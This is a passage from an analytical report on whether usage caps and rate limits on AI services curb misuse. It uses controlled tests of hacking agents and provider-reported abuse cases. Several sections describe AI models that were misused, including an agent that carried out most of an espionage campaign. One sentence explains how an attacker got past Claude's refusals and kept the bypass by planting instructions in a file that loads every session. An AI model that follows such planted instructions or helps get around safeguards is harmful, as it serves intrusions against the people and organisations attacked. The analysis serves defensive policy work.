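A low threshold provides plenty of data, but most of it may be irrelevant. Reich and Porter compare using such data to predicting the rainfall from tropical storms based on thunderstorms. A high threshold keeps only the relevant events, but there are very few of them. To evaluate a policy, a researcher would have to estimate the tail both with and without it, leaving even less data for each estimate.

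Counting near misses is the most promising remedy where good records exist. Near misses include attacks that police stopped, attacks in which the gun jammed and attacks that wounded people without killing them. If they are ten times as common as high-fatality shootings, the 59 years in the power calculation fall to about six. This assumes that whatever reduces near misses also reduces disasters, which can be badly wrong. A magazine limit that turns a massacre into an attack with two deaths adds a near miss, so the count could go up because the law works. Researchers should count near misses and completed attacks together and record how far each one got.

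Schell, Smart and Morral recommend Bayesian estimates for most gun-policy studies. These estimates combine the data with a prior judgement about plausible effects and give a range of probabilities, such as a 75% chance that a law reduces deaths. Legislators can use that more easily than a finding of "not significant". But when there are few events, the estimates depend heavily on the prior judgement, and opponents in the gun debate are unlikely to agree on one.

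### Recorded misuse of AI is not a random sample

A shooting that kills six people almost always reaches the news, but misuse of AI can go undetected even by the provider, and the provider may not disclose the cases it finds. The public record therefore consists of what providers detected and chose to publish. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better monitoring or a greater willingness to publish.

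High volume also makes detection more likely. Suppose each fraudulent message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm. A campaign of 100,000 messages will almost certainly raise at least one, but a campaign of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance. If there are 100 large campaigns and 1,000 small ones, the provider will detect about 100 large ones and 95 small ones. Large campaigns will then make up about half of those in its records, though they are only one in eleven of all campaigns. Such records make volume seem more important to misuse, and caps more useful, than they really are.

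A cap can also change the records without changing the harm. Suppose a scammer responds to a new quota by splitting 100,000 messages among 100 accounts that the provider can't link, and the provider always detects misuse too late to stop any messages. Before the quota, the provider recorded one campaign of 100,000 messages. Now it records about ten accounts with 1,000 messages each and misses the other 90. The recorded volume falls by about 90%, but the same people receive the same messages.

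Providers could reduce this bias by having staff review a random sample of accounts, including ones that have not been flagged. If reviewers find fraud in 3 of 10,000 randomly chosen accounts, a provider with ten million accounts probably has a few thousand fraudulent ones. Reviewers would have to read a great deal to find each case, and they would intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing suspicious.

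A second source of reports, such as complaints from victims, gives another check on the number of campaigns. Suppose the provider's monitors find 40 campaigns, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitors found 12 of the 30 that victims reported, or 40%. If they found the same share of all campaigns, the total is about 100. This assumes the two lists are independent, but large campaigns are more likely to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher.

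### A feasible study of AI limits

AI providers could run a much better study than any that exists on magazine limits. Unlike researchers who study gun laws, they can randomly choose which accounts get a lower limit and when, and they can study some kinds of misuse that are common enough to count.

*Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) describes how to plan a policy evaluation as though it were a randomised trial, and how to analyse it when places adopt a policy at different times. An AI provider could run the trial itself. Suppose it wants to know whether to cut its daily quota from 1,000 requests to 500:

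1. The provider groups accounts that share a payment card, device or phone number, so that one person's known accounts all get the same limit.
2. Within each account tier, it randomly assigns these groups to four waves. It lowers the quota for one wave every three months, and the waves still waiting serve as the comparison.
3. It applies any other new safeguard to every wave at the same time.
4. Reviewers look for misuse in random samples from every wave, without knowing which quota an account has.
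5. Before the first change, the provider publishes the outcomes it will measure and how it will analyse them.

Randomising within tiers matters because customers usually reach a higher tier by spending more. If the provider lowered the quota only for its cheapest tier, it would be comparing different kinds of customer. It would also have only a handful of tiers, which is worse than having 50 states to compare.

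The analysis should compare each wave only with waves that still have the old quota. Attackers will adapt, so the effect in the first wave may fade over the year, and a wave whose results are still changing is a poor baseline for later waves.

Three outcomes would cover most of the harm for which volume matters:

- **Victims contacted.** The provider counts the people who received a fraudulent message, with no minimum size for a campaign. One campaign could dominate the total, so it should also report how many campaigns reached at least 1, 100 and 10,000 people, and how the total changes without the largest one.
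- **Systems entered.** This is the number of computers or networks that attackers broke into with the model's help, as confirmed by their owners. The confirmations will come late and many break-ins will stay hidden, so this outcome will probably be the noisiest.
- **Time to closure.** The clock starts at an account's first harmful request and stops when the provider closes the account. A lower quota can lengthen this time without increasing the harm, so the provider should also report how much harmful output the account produced before closure.

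Such a study can measure only harms that happen often. According to the power calculation, to detect a 30% fall the provider needs about 148 campaigns among accounts with the old quota and would expect about 104 among an equal number of accounts with the new one. If it would normally confirm 25 campaigns a month in each group, this takes six months. If clustering doubles the variance, it takes a year, and a staggered design may need somewhat longer because the two groups are rarely the same size. Harms that happen once a year are too rare to measure this way, so the provider would have to count earlier steps, such as attempts that its safeguards blocked, and accept the weaknesses of near-miss data.

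Displacement is the hardest part of measuring a quota's effect. Suppose the groups with the old and new quotas would each have had 100 campaigns, but the lower quota leads 20 scammers to move their campaigns to new accounts that happen to have the old one. The provider then finds 80 campaigns under the new quota and 120 under the old, so the new quota seems to have reduced misuse by a third even though the total is still 200. This differs from the case of guns, where movement across borders tends to hide a real effect.

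To detect such moves, the provider could trace scammers by reused details such as payment information, web domains and message wording, and count each scammer once across all accounts. It could also vary the share of accounts with the lower quota, for example 25% in some countries and 75% in others. If the total number of victims in a country doesn't fall as the share rises, the quota is probably only moving the misuse around.

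Tracking scammers who move to other companies requires providers to cooperate. They could send coded versions of the same identifiers to a neutral organisation, which would report how many scammers reappeared elsewhere without revealing customers' data to competitors. This would still miss scammers who switched to open-weight models on their own machines. They leave traces only on the victims' side, so the study should also follow fraud reports from banks, email services and police, whichever model the scammer used.

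## Controlled tests: what more requests and tokens buy

No AI provider appears to have published a randomised trial of its own limits. Laboratory tests are the next best evidence, because researchers can change one limit or one budget at a time. Most of these tests measure what a model can do with a given amount of use. One test from November 2026 compares several kinds of limit against the same attacker.

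### Which limits relieve an overloaded server

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that make a reasoning model write far more than the question needs, which ties up the provider's chips. To imitate a commercial service, the researchers ran a model on one graphics processor and sent it a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. About 90% of the requests came from 200 honest accounts, and the rest from an attacker with 20 accounts spread over five network addresses.

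The load figures below are the number of requests running on the server at the same time. The last column gives the share of the attack's extra load (the rise from 2.2 to 17.4) that each defence removed.

| Situation | Running requests | Extra load removed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | |
| Rate limits per user | 16.4 | 7% |
| Cap on the length of each reply | 6.2 | 74% |
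| Spending cap, attacker uses one account | 13.2 | 28% |
| Spending cap, attacker rotates accounts | 15.6 | 12% |
| Blocking, attacker uses one address | 7.4 | 66% |
| Blocking, attacker rotates addresses | 19.3 | None |

The rate limits failed because the attacker sent so few requests. The server received one request every three seconds, or about 1,000 in all, and about 100 of these were hostile. Each hostile account sent five, or one every ten minutes, while the limit allowed 20 a minute. The honest accounts sent four or five requests each, so no cap on the number of requests could have separated the two groups. The limit of 10,000 tokens a minute didn't help much either. The server generated about 60 tokens a second for each request, or 3,600 a minute, so a single long reply could not reach the limit.

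A standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, explains why the cap on reply length did better:

running requests = arrivals per second × average seconds per request

One request arrived every three seconds, so an average of 2.2 running requests implies that each took about 7 seconds, and an average of 17.4 implies about 52 seconds. A rate limit reduces arrivals, but the extra load came from longer requests. A length cap of 8,192 tokens cut the average time per request to about 19 seconds.

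The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Blocking addresses surely doesn't add load, yet the measured load was higher with rotating addresses than with no defence. If the measure can vary by two between runs, the fall from 17.4 to 16.4 under rate limits may not be a real effect. Another defence, which cut off suspicious requests partway through, raised the load to 26.0. Miao and colleagues think new attack requests took up the capacity it freed. This explanation is hard to follow, because requests arrived at a fixed rate and stopping some early should have left fewer running.

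An eightfold rise in load also slowed replies to honest users by less than a factor of eight. Their wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, and the rest of the reply came about a quarter more slowly.

This test measures overload, not harm to third parties such as the targets of a scam. The load grew roughly in proportion to the tokens the attacker used and hardly at all with the number of requests, so a cap has to apply to the quantity that causes the harm. A limit of 20 requests a minute might well slow down someone sending phishing messages, but Miao and colleagues did not test this.

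### Larger budgets for hacking agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the best measurements of how much extra tokens help. It gives agents (models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own) a hacking task and a token budget, and records how often they succeed within that budget.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular raised token budgets to between 10 and 50 times the usual level. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

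A cap has to be severe to reduce success much on such a curve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The gain is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. Halving the larger budget would therefore only reduce the success rate from 30% to about 25%. To halve the success rate, a provider would have to cut the budget to about a seventh, or 7 million tokens.

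Individual tasks look more like thresholds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task and found that the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Each increase in tokens makes another group of tasks possible, so the average over many tasks rises smoothly even if each task has a fairly definite minimum.

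AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a permanent cap of 20 million tokens per person would have stopped every model from finishing.

AISI ends a run when the token budget is gone, but a customer's allowance usually refills. At the overload test's limit of 10,000 tokens a minute, an agent could use 30 million tokens in 50 hours. With a quota of a million tokens a day, the same work would take a month. The experiments therefore show what a fixed total would prevent, but only how long a quota or rate limit would delay an attacker.

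Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. On difficult tasks, the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked) fell and then rose as the token budget grew, because the agent had often already gone wrong in the longest runs. A cap above the budget where cost per success is lowest mostly stops runs that waste the attacker's money.

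### Why a fixed cap loosens over time

The thresholds also change as models improve. AISI normally limits its agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so it can compare older and newer models. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time within that limit on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, succeeded within the same limit on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. A token cap that stopped serious attacks with Sonnet 4.5 would have allowed them with Mythos Preview.

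Newer models also gain more from very large budgets. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in these tests and expects that more would have improved the results further.

Those networks had no active defenders, and the agents started with access. The lack of defenders matters for judging limits, because a cap that spreads an intrusion over a month could either give a security team more time to notice it or make the intruder's activity look more like ordinary traffic. AISI plans to add defenders to its tests, which could help show which effect is larger.

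### Work that extra tokens do not help

Hacking responds unusually well to larger budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared it with other kinds of work, using seven sets of tasks. The gains beyond the budgets that testers normally use varied enormously:

| Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
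|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics test used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means between one and two more problems solved. The medical result is clearer, since all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. This is the saturating shape, and it flattens so early that a cap low enough to reduce performance would interrupt a single long consultation. If advice on dangerous biology behaves like ordinary medical advice, token caps will do little to limit it. The experiment did not test whether it does, and a long laboratory project may need many separate consultations.

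Extra attempts helped most when the model got feedback on whether each one was right. On the expert questions, repeated answers added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. Without feedback, models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, especially in the medical conversations. A hacker can get this kind of feedback by running an exploit to see whether it works, but a novice with chemical instructions may have no safe way to check them.

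McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several short ones that shared the same total budget. Short runs worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks where the agent had to keep changing the same computer environment. Someone who splits work among many accounts should therefore gain more on questions than on a long intrusion. Splitting a long intrusion isn't impossible, though, because the researchers' own agents continued past their memory limits by working from summaries of what they had done.

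### A discovery that cost $100,000

Some projects need far more than 100 million tokens. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such research projects, both done with Mythos Preview. The first was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) that is a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices customers pay.

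The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice. So the budget seems to have made up for expertise the operator lacked. A spending cap would have been a barrier here. At $500 a month, the cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, one account would need almost 17 years to spend $100,000, though 200 accounts could spend it in a month.

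A limit on parallel work might also have mattered. Two agents examined the central idea. One dismissed it too early, but the other found a way to make it work and eventually convinced the first. If only one agent could have run at a time, the search might have ended with the first agent's dismissal.

The attack on HAWK fits the threshold shape until someone discovers it and the single-output shape afterwards. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the result includes working code that breaks a deliberately weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. If an attack like this ever worked on a system in use, a cap could help only before someone found the attack.

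Anthropic did not repeat the search with $10,000 or $50,000, so we don't know whether less than $100,000 would have been enough. The second project, an attack on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 and used a billion output tokens. Its first runs found nothing because Claude treated the problem as hopeless. The researcher got past this by telling the model to look for new ideas, so the instructions mattered as well as the budget.

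Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. When people have to check the results by hand, a modest slowdown of the model may not delay the project. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

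Where one answer is enough to do harm, the useful measurement is how the chance of getting it grows with the number of queries. In the forecasts by Jones and colleagues mentioned earlier, the success probability of the best query among n, written p(n), roughly followed

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that the researchers estimated from the ten most effective queries in each sample.

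Suppose the best of 100 queries works one time in a million, and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The negative natural log of the probability then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%.

In this invented example, cutting n, the number of different queries that all users send, from 100,000 to 10,000 makes the best query about eight times less effective. But one account's quota may barely change n. A large service answers billions of queries a day. If one user publishes a query that works, the others no longer need to search for one.

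The forecasts were useful but rough. Across all the settings for dangerous substances, the predicted highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The team also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query works often.

These results support the single-output shape for a model that usually refuses. They don't cover people who change their approach after each failure, because the researchers drew all the queries for a substance from one fixed source. Research on defeating safeguards suggests that persistent, adaptive users succeed more often. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, on models from 2024. The researchers mostly measured the chance that a particular sentence or keyword would appear, which does not show that someone could make the substance.

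### Persuasion over eight weeks and in one conversation

Persuasion seems to depend on volume much less than hacking does. In the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla described earlier, eight weeks of covert argument shifted answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21 points. The gap was smaller but still wide on a broader measure of attitudes, at 0.034 standard deviations against 0.36.

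The result is evidence against a proportional relationship for each user, but it doesn't show whether the effect of covert persuasion levels off quickly or each covert remark does almost nothing from the start. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of the same treatment, for example by giving different groups one, four and eight weeks of covert argument. A cap on each user's messages would achieve little either way.

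Harm could still grow with the number of users. If a chatbot with ten million users shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, about 100,000 people would give a different answer. The chatbot's operator would then be the one misusing the model, so a limit on each user would not address the misuse, but a limit on the operator's whole account might.

Restricting live conversations would also leave campaigns able to use fixed messages written by AI, which they can copy freely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed message, so the message achieved about two-thirds to seven-tenths of the effect of a conversation. For one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained a month later.

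*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a speed throttle. The AI in the study beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it could deliver more information in the same time. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it. They changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which restriction mattered. A provider that imposed both would weaken live persuasion but hardly affect messages written in advance, because readers never see how long the model took to write them.

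## Misuse cases recorded by providers: volume, speed and harm

The best evidence of how much volume and speed matter to real criminals and spies comes from AI companies' accounts of the users they have banned. Laboratory tests can't show this, because they measure what a model can do with a given allowance. The most detailed collection of these accounts is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

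Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Large campaigns are also easier to detect, as explained earlier, and outsiders can check few of the figures. Most importantly, nobody ran the same fraud or break-in under a tighter limit, so we can only estimate from each case's own figures whether one would have changed the outcome.

A limit could have helped by reducing the total amount of harmful output, or by slowing an attack until someone reacted. It can do one without the other, because some attacks move quickly but need little output, and others need a lot of output but can be carried out slowly.

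### A dating fraud with 2.36 million messages

An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-15001. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins once they ran out of free messages and matches.

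| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per second | 2.36 million ÷ 1.21 million seconds | About 2 |
| Per persona | 2.36 million ÷ 4,700 | About 500, or 36 a day |
| Per person reached | 2.36 million ÷ 25,000 | About 94, or 7 a day |

Anthropic gives only minimum counts of personas and people, so the true rates per persona and per person may be lower. Seven messages a day is ordinary for a dating app, and the studio made its money by running thousands of such conversations at once. The case is close to the proportional shape, in which each extra message does about the same harm.

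A cap on the studio's total use would therefore have made a large difference, but providers apply limits to each account. A total quota of 1,000 requests a day would have allowed 14,000 messages in two weeks, enough for about 150 people at 94 messages each. A total rate limit of 20 requests a minute would have allowed about 400,000 messages, enough for about 4,300 people. With the same limits applied per account, the studio could have sent all its messages using 169 accounts under the quota or six under the rate limit. It was already rotating its access through resellers, so lower limits would mainly have raised its costs.

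Slower replies would hardly have hindered the studio, since a real person on a dating app may take hours to answer. If each reply had taken a minute, the studio could have kept its pace by running about 120 requests at once, so a speed throttle would have worked only with a tight batch limit.

The studio could also have replaced Claude. About a quarter of the profiles were real people, and a small model from another company suggested replies for them to send. That model could probably have run more of the conversations itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work.

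It is also unclear how much harm a smaller operation would have done. Anthropic reports how many people the personas talked to but not how much money those people lost. If most of the money came from a few users, a studio sending half as many messages could have concentrated on those users and kept most of its income.

### An espionage campaign at several requests per second

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and broke into a few of its targets.

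Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided what to steal. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic says they made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced the rate as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. The correction greatly lowers the number of accounts the group would need to stay within a per-account limit. With a cap of 20 requests a minute, it would need nine accounts to send three requests a second, but 9,000 to send 3,000 a second.

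In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the results. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Slowing the model would therefore have slowed the campaign almost in proportion, unless Claude spent much of that time waiting for scans and downloads to finish.

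If a batch limit had forced the group to attack one organisation at a time, then at the speeds in these examples, looking for weaknesses in 30 organisations would have taken 30 to 120 hours. Emptying databases at five of them would have taken another 10 to 30 hours, so the campaign would have lasted about two to six days. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation after detecting it and banned accounts as it identified them, so the group might still have finished. If every step had also taken ten times as long, the campaign would have lasted 17 to 63 days, and the bans would probably have prevented some of the intrusions. But a well-organised group would attack its most valuable targets first, so the harm would fall proportionally less than the number of intrusions.

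This estimate assumes that Anthropic would have detected the slower campaign just as early, which is doubtful. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and it treats the request rate as proof that an AI was working autonomously. A cap that held the group to a human pace would have removed some of that evidence.

Claude's mistakes would have made a cap more restrictive for the group. Its output sometimes listed passwords as obtained when they didn't work, or described public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, and under a tight quota each false lead would have used up requests they needed elsewhere.

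Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed the case because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could look for. The figures above therefore rely on Anthropic's own account.

### Break-ins that take hours

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic banned several groups of accounts whose users it suspects are affiliates. In one case, the users went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. In another, they started with one stolen developer token (a digital key) and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

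Here the total amount of AI use may matter less than how quickly the victim can react. Suppose the model's part of an attack takes A hours, everything else takes B hours, and a cap makes the model s times slower. A defender who reacts after R hours can stop the attack because of the cap only if

A + B < R < sA + B

In a three-hour takeover, the model's work might take 2.5 hours and everything else half an hour. A defender who reacts within two hours doesn't need the cap. To give a defender who reacts after 12 hours a chance, the cap would have to make the model at least 4.6 times slower. For a defender who takes two days, it would have to make the model at least 19 times slower.

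A smaller slowdown can still help when the theft takes a long time. One affiliate stole over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The table is based on the assumptions that the theft went at a steady pace and that the model's speed determined that pace.

| Defender stops the theft after | Token sets stolen at the actual speed | Token sets stolen at half speed |
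|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | About 740 | About 370 |
| 34 hours | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| 72 hours | 2,100 | 2,100 |

Halving the speed halves the loss if someone reacts within 34 hours, but makes no difference if nobody reacts for three days. Anthropic does not report how quickly the victims noticed. Check Point Research argues that existing defences suit the pace of human attackers. If so, long delays in reacting are more likely.

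The affiliates' largest task probably used little AI while it ran. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys with TruffleHog, an ordinary scanning tool. Claude may have helped build the system, but a limit on requests would not have slowed the scanning. Some of the affiliates also used AI keys stolen from their victims to run attacks, and a limit on the affiliates' own accounts would not have affected those attacks.

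Speed also matters after a break-in, when security companies learn to recognise the attacker's software. Anthropic describes a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. If defenders find a way to detect the malware once a week and each rebuild takes an hour, the malware is detectable less than 1% of the time. A cap that stretched the rebuild to ten hours would raise that to 6%, which is still low, so defenders would also need to find new versions faster.

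### Large thefts with few prompts

The same technology can do a lot of damage at low volume. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Researchers at the security company Gambit recovered the attacker's records. According to Check Point Research's summary of them, 1,088 prompts led the AI to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, an average of 32 prompts and 156 commands per session.

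Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions...* reports that the stolen data included 195 million tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. That is about 180,000 tax records per prompt, whereas the dating fraud needed about 94 messages for each person it reached. A stolen record may never be used against anyone, so this comparison of scale does not show which crime did more harm.

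A quota of 1,000 requests a day would barely have affected this attacker. If each command took one request, all 5,317 commands would have fit into six days. At 100 requests a day, they would have taken 54 days, about as long as the campaign lasted. Doubling the campaign's length would have required a quota of about 50 requests a day, a third of what the attacker used in an average session. Many honest programmers would also hit that limit.

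A limit on attempts to get past Claude's refusals would not have delayed the attacker much either. According to Live Science, the attacker got past them in 40 minutes. Check Point Research explains that the attacker then put hacking instructions in a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, so the attacker did not have to get past the refusals again. Even if a cap had made the first attempt take ten times as long, it would have added about six hours.

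Some details are in dispute. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach and that the state of Jalisco denied having suffered one. OpenAI told reporters that its models had refused to help, but Gambit's records show the attacker using GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data. *AI in the Breach*, from a second security company, Dragos, supports part of the account. It confirms a serious intrusion at a water utility, where the attacker also tried to reach the equipment that runs the plant.

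Claims Journal reports that Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's findings. If Gambit had not found the records, this case might never have become public.

Software can also keep doing harm after a model has written it. Anthropic banned a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local computers with its own AI model. The ban stopped the consultant's work on the design but left the system running. A tight quota might have delayed its construction, but no limit on Claude could reduce the number of people it monitored once it was running.

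### Biology projects

Anthropic's biology cases involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It included the cases because the same research could help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

In one case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research would identify genes that orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, use to disable the immune system. It aimed to show that deleting one such gene weakens the virus. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the doses and the statistical plan. Anthropic's filters allowed the requests.

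A tighter limit would probably have changed little. A quota that spread the hour's work over a week would have only briefly delayed a project that needs funding, a high-containment laboratory and live animals. The user got access through a reseller whose dozen or more customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A low cap on the reseller's account might have incidentally restricted this user along with all the other customers.

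Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Suppose there were 3,000 messages over 30 days, or 100 a day. A quota of 1,000 a day would have had no effect, and a quota of 20 would have stretched the same conversations to five months. The researcher could have asked fewer questions or read the scientific literature instead.

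Anthropic judged that Claude's help in the bird flu case was "limited" and mainly clerical, covering data analysis, study ideas and experimental design. The help was limited mainly because filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher relied on two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. In this case, restricting the model's capability seems to have reduced Claude's help more than a limit on volume could have. Anthropic made no similar estimate for the grant application.

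Greenblatt argues that a long project gives a provider many chances to catch a dangerous user. In the bird flu case, Anthropic did find the researcher, but only after weeks of messages. More messages make detection easier only if someone examines enough of them and can recognise a worrying project from questions that look like ordinary science.

There is little data on how common such projects are, but Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. A strict cap on biology questions would therefore mostly have restricted harmless research, even within this suspicious group.

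### Propaganda that few people read

High-volume misuse doesn't always cause much harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Anthropic found that most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers. If the agency had published half as many articles, the harm would probably have been about the same.

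By contrast, one person working for a Russian influence operation used Claude to prepare material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic rated this operation's reach at four on a six-level scale and the French network's at two. The radio station already had an audience, while the French agency had to build one from nothing. This matches the persuasion experiments, in which finding an audience was a bigger obstacle than producing messages.

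Anthropic stopped the French network early, so its small audience may partly reflect the ban. If the network would have attracted more readers with more time, closing the account quickly was more useful than lowering its quota would have been.

### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a less selective picture than a few striking cases because it examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

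The number of techniques a user employed correlated only weakly with the risk score, accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores (r = 0.27, r² = 0.07). The median user employed 16 techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with only 30, while several low-risk users employed more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the riskiest users are not always the most prolific.

These figures count techniques rather than requests, so they are only indirect evidence about throughput. Someone who sends a million phishing messages may use a single technique, while a student who tries 30 techniques once each may send only a few hundred requests. The 13,873 observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, which suggests that the researchers recorded each technique about once per account, however often the user repeated it.

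The selection of accounts may also weaken the correlation. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which leaves out users who did too little to attract attention. If those users used few techniques and had low scores, including them would make the correlation look stronger. The score is also a judgement about risk and does not measure damage.

The type of activity was a better guide. The 54 users who had Claude help them move from one computer to others inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832 users. Scores did not differ detectably between people who used only the chat service, only the API or only the coding tools, so a provider that tightened limits on just one of these would not single out the most dangerous users.

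Anthropic could test the link between throughput and risk more directly by comparing each account's score with its total requests, its requests in its busiest hour and the time before its ban. It would also need the same figures for a random sample of ordinary accounts, because a cap is useful only if it restricts dangerous users more than everyone else.

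## Account pools, stolen keys and other models

The main objection to limits is that when a provider caps or bans an account, the person behind it can open another, steal one or switch to a different model. This resembles Kleck's argument about spare magazines. The AI companies' records include some figures on these workarounds.

Suppose a cap appears to spare 1,000 fraud victims a month on one service. Scammers move a share m of the lost work elsewhere, where it is r times as effective as before. The real reduction is then

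real reduction = apparent reduction × (1 − m × r)

If m is 80% and r is 75%, the scammers defraud 600 other people and the cap spares 400. If they move everything to a substitute that works just as well, the cap spares nobody. A substitute with weaker safeguards could raise r above 100%. No provider seems to have measured m or r, but recorded cases give a rough idea of both.

### How much each account sends

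The best figures come from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals that do it covertly with Claude, using accounts opened under false identities or with stolen payment details. A model trained this way can gain some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and if the rival releases the weights, anyone can use that model. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and the counts and attributions below are its own.

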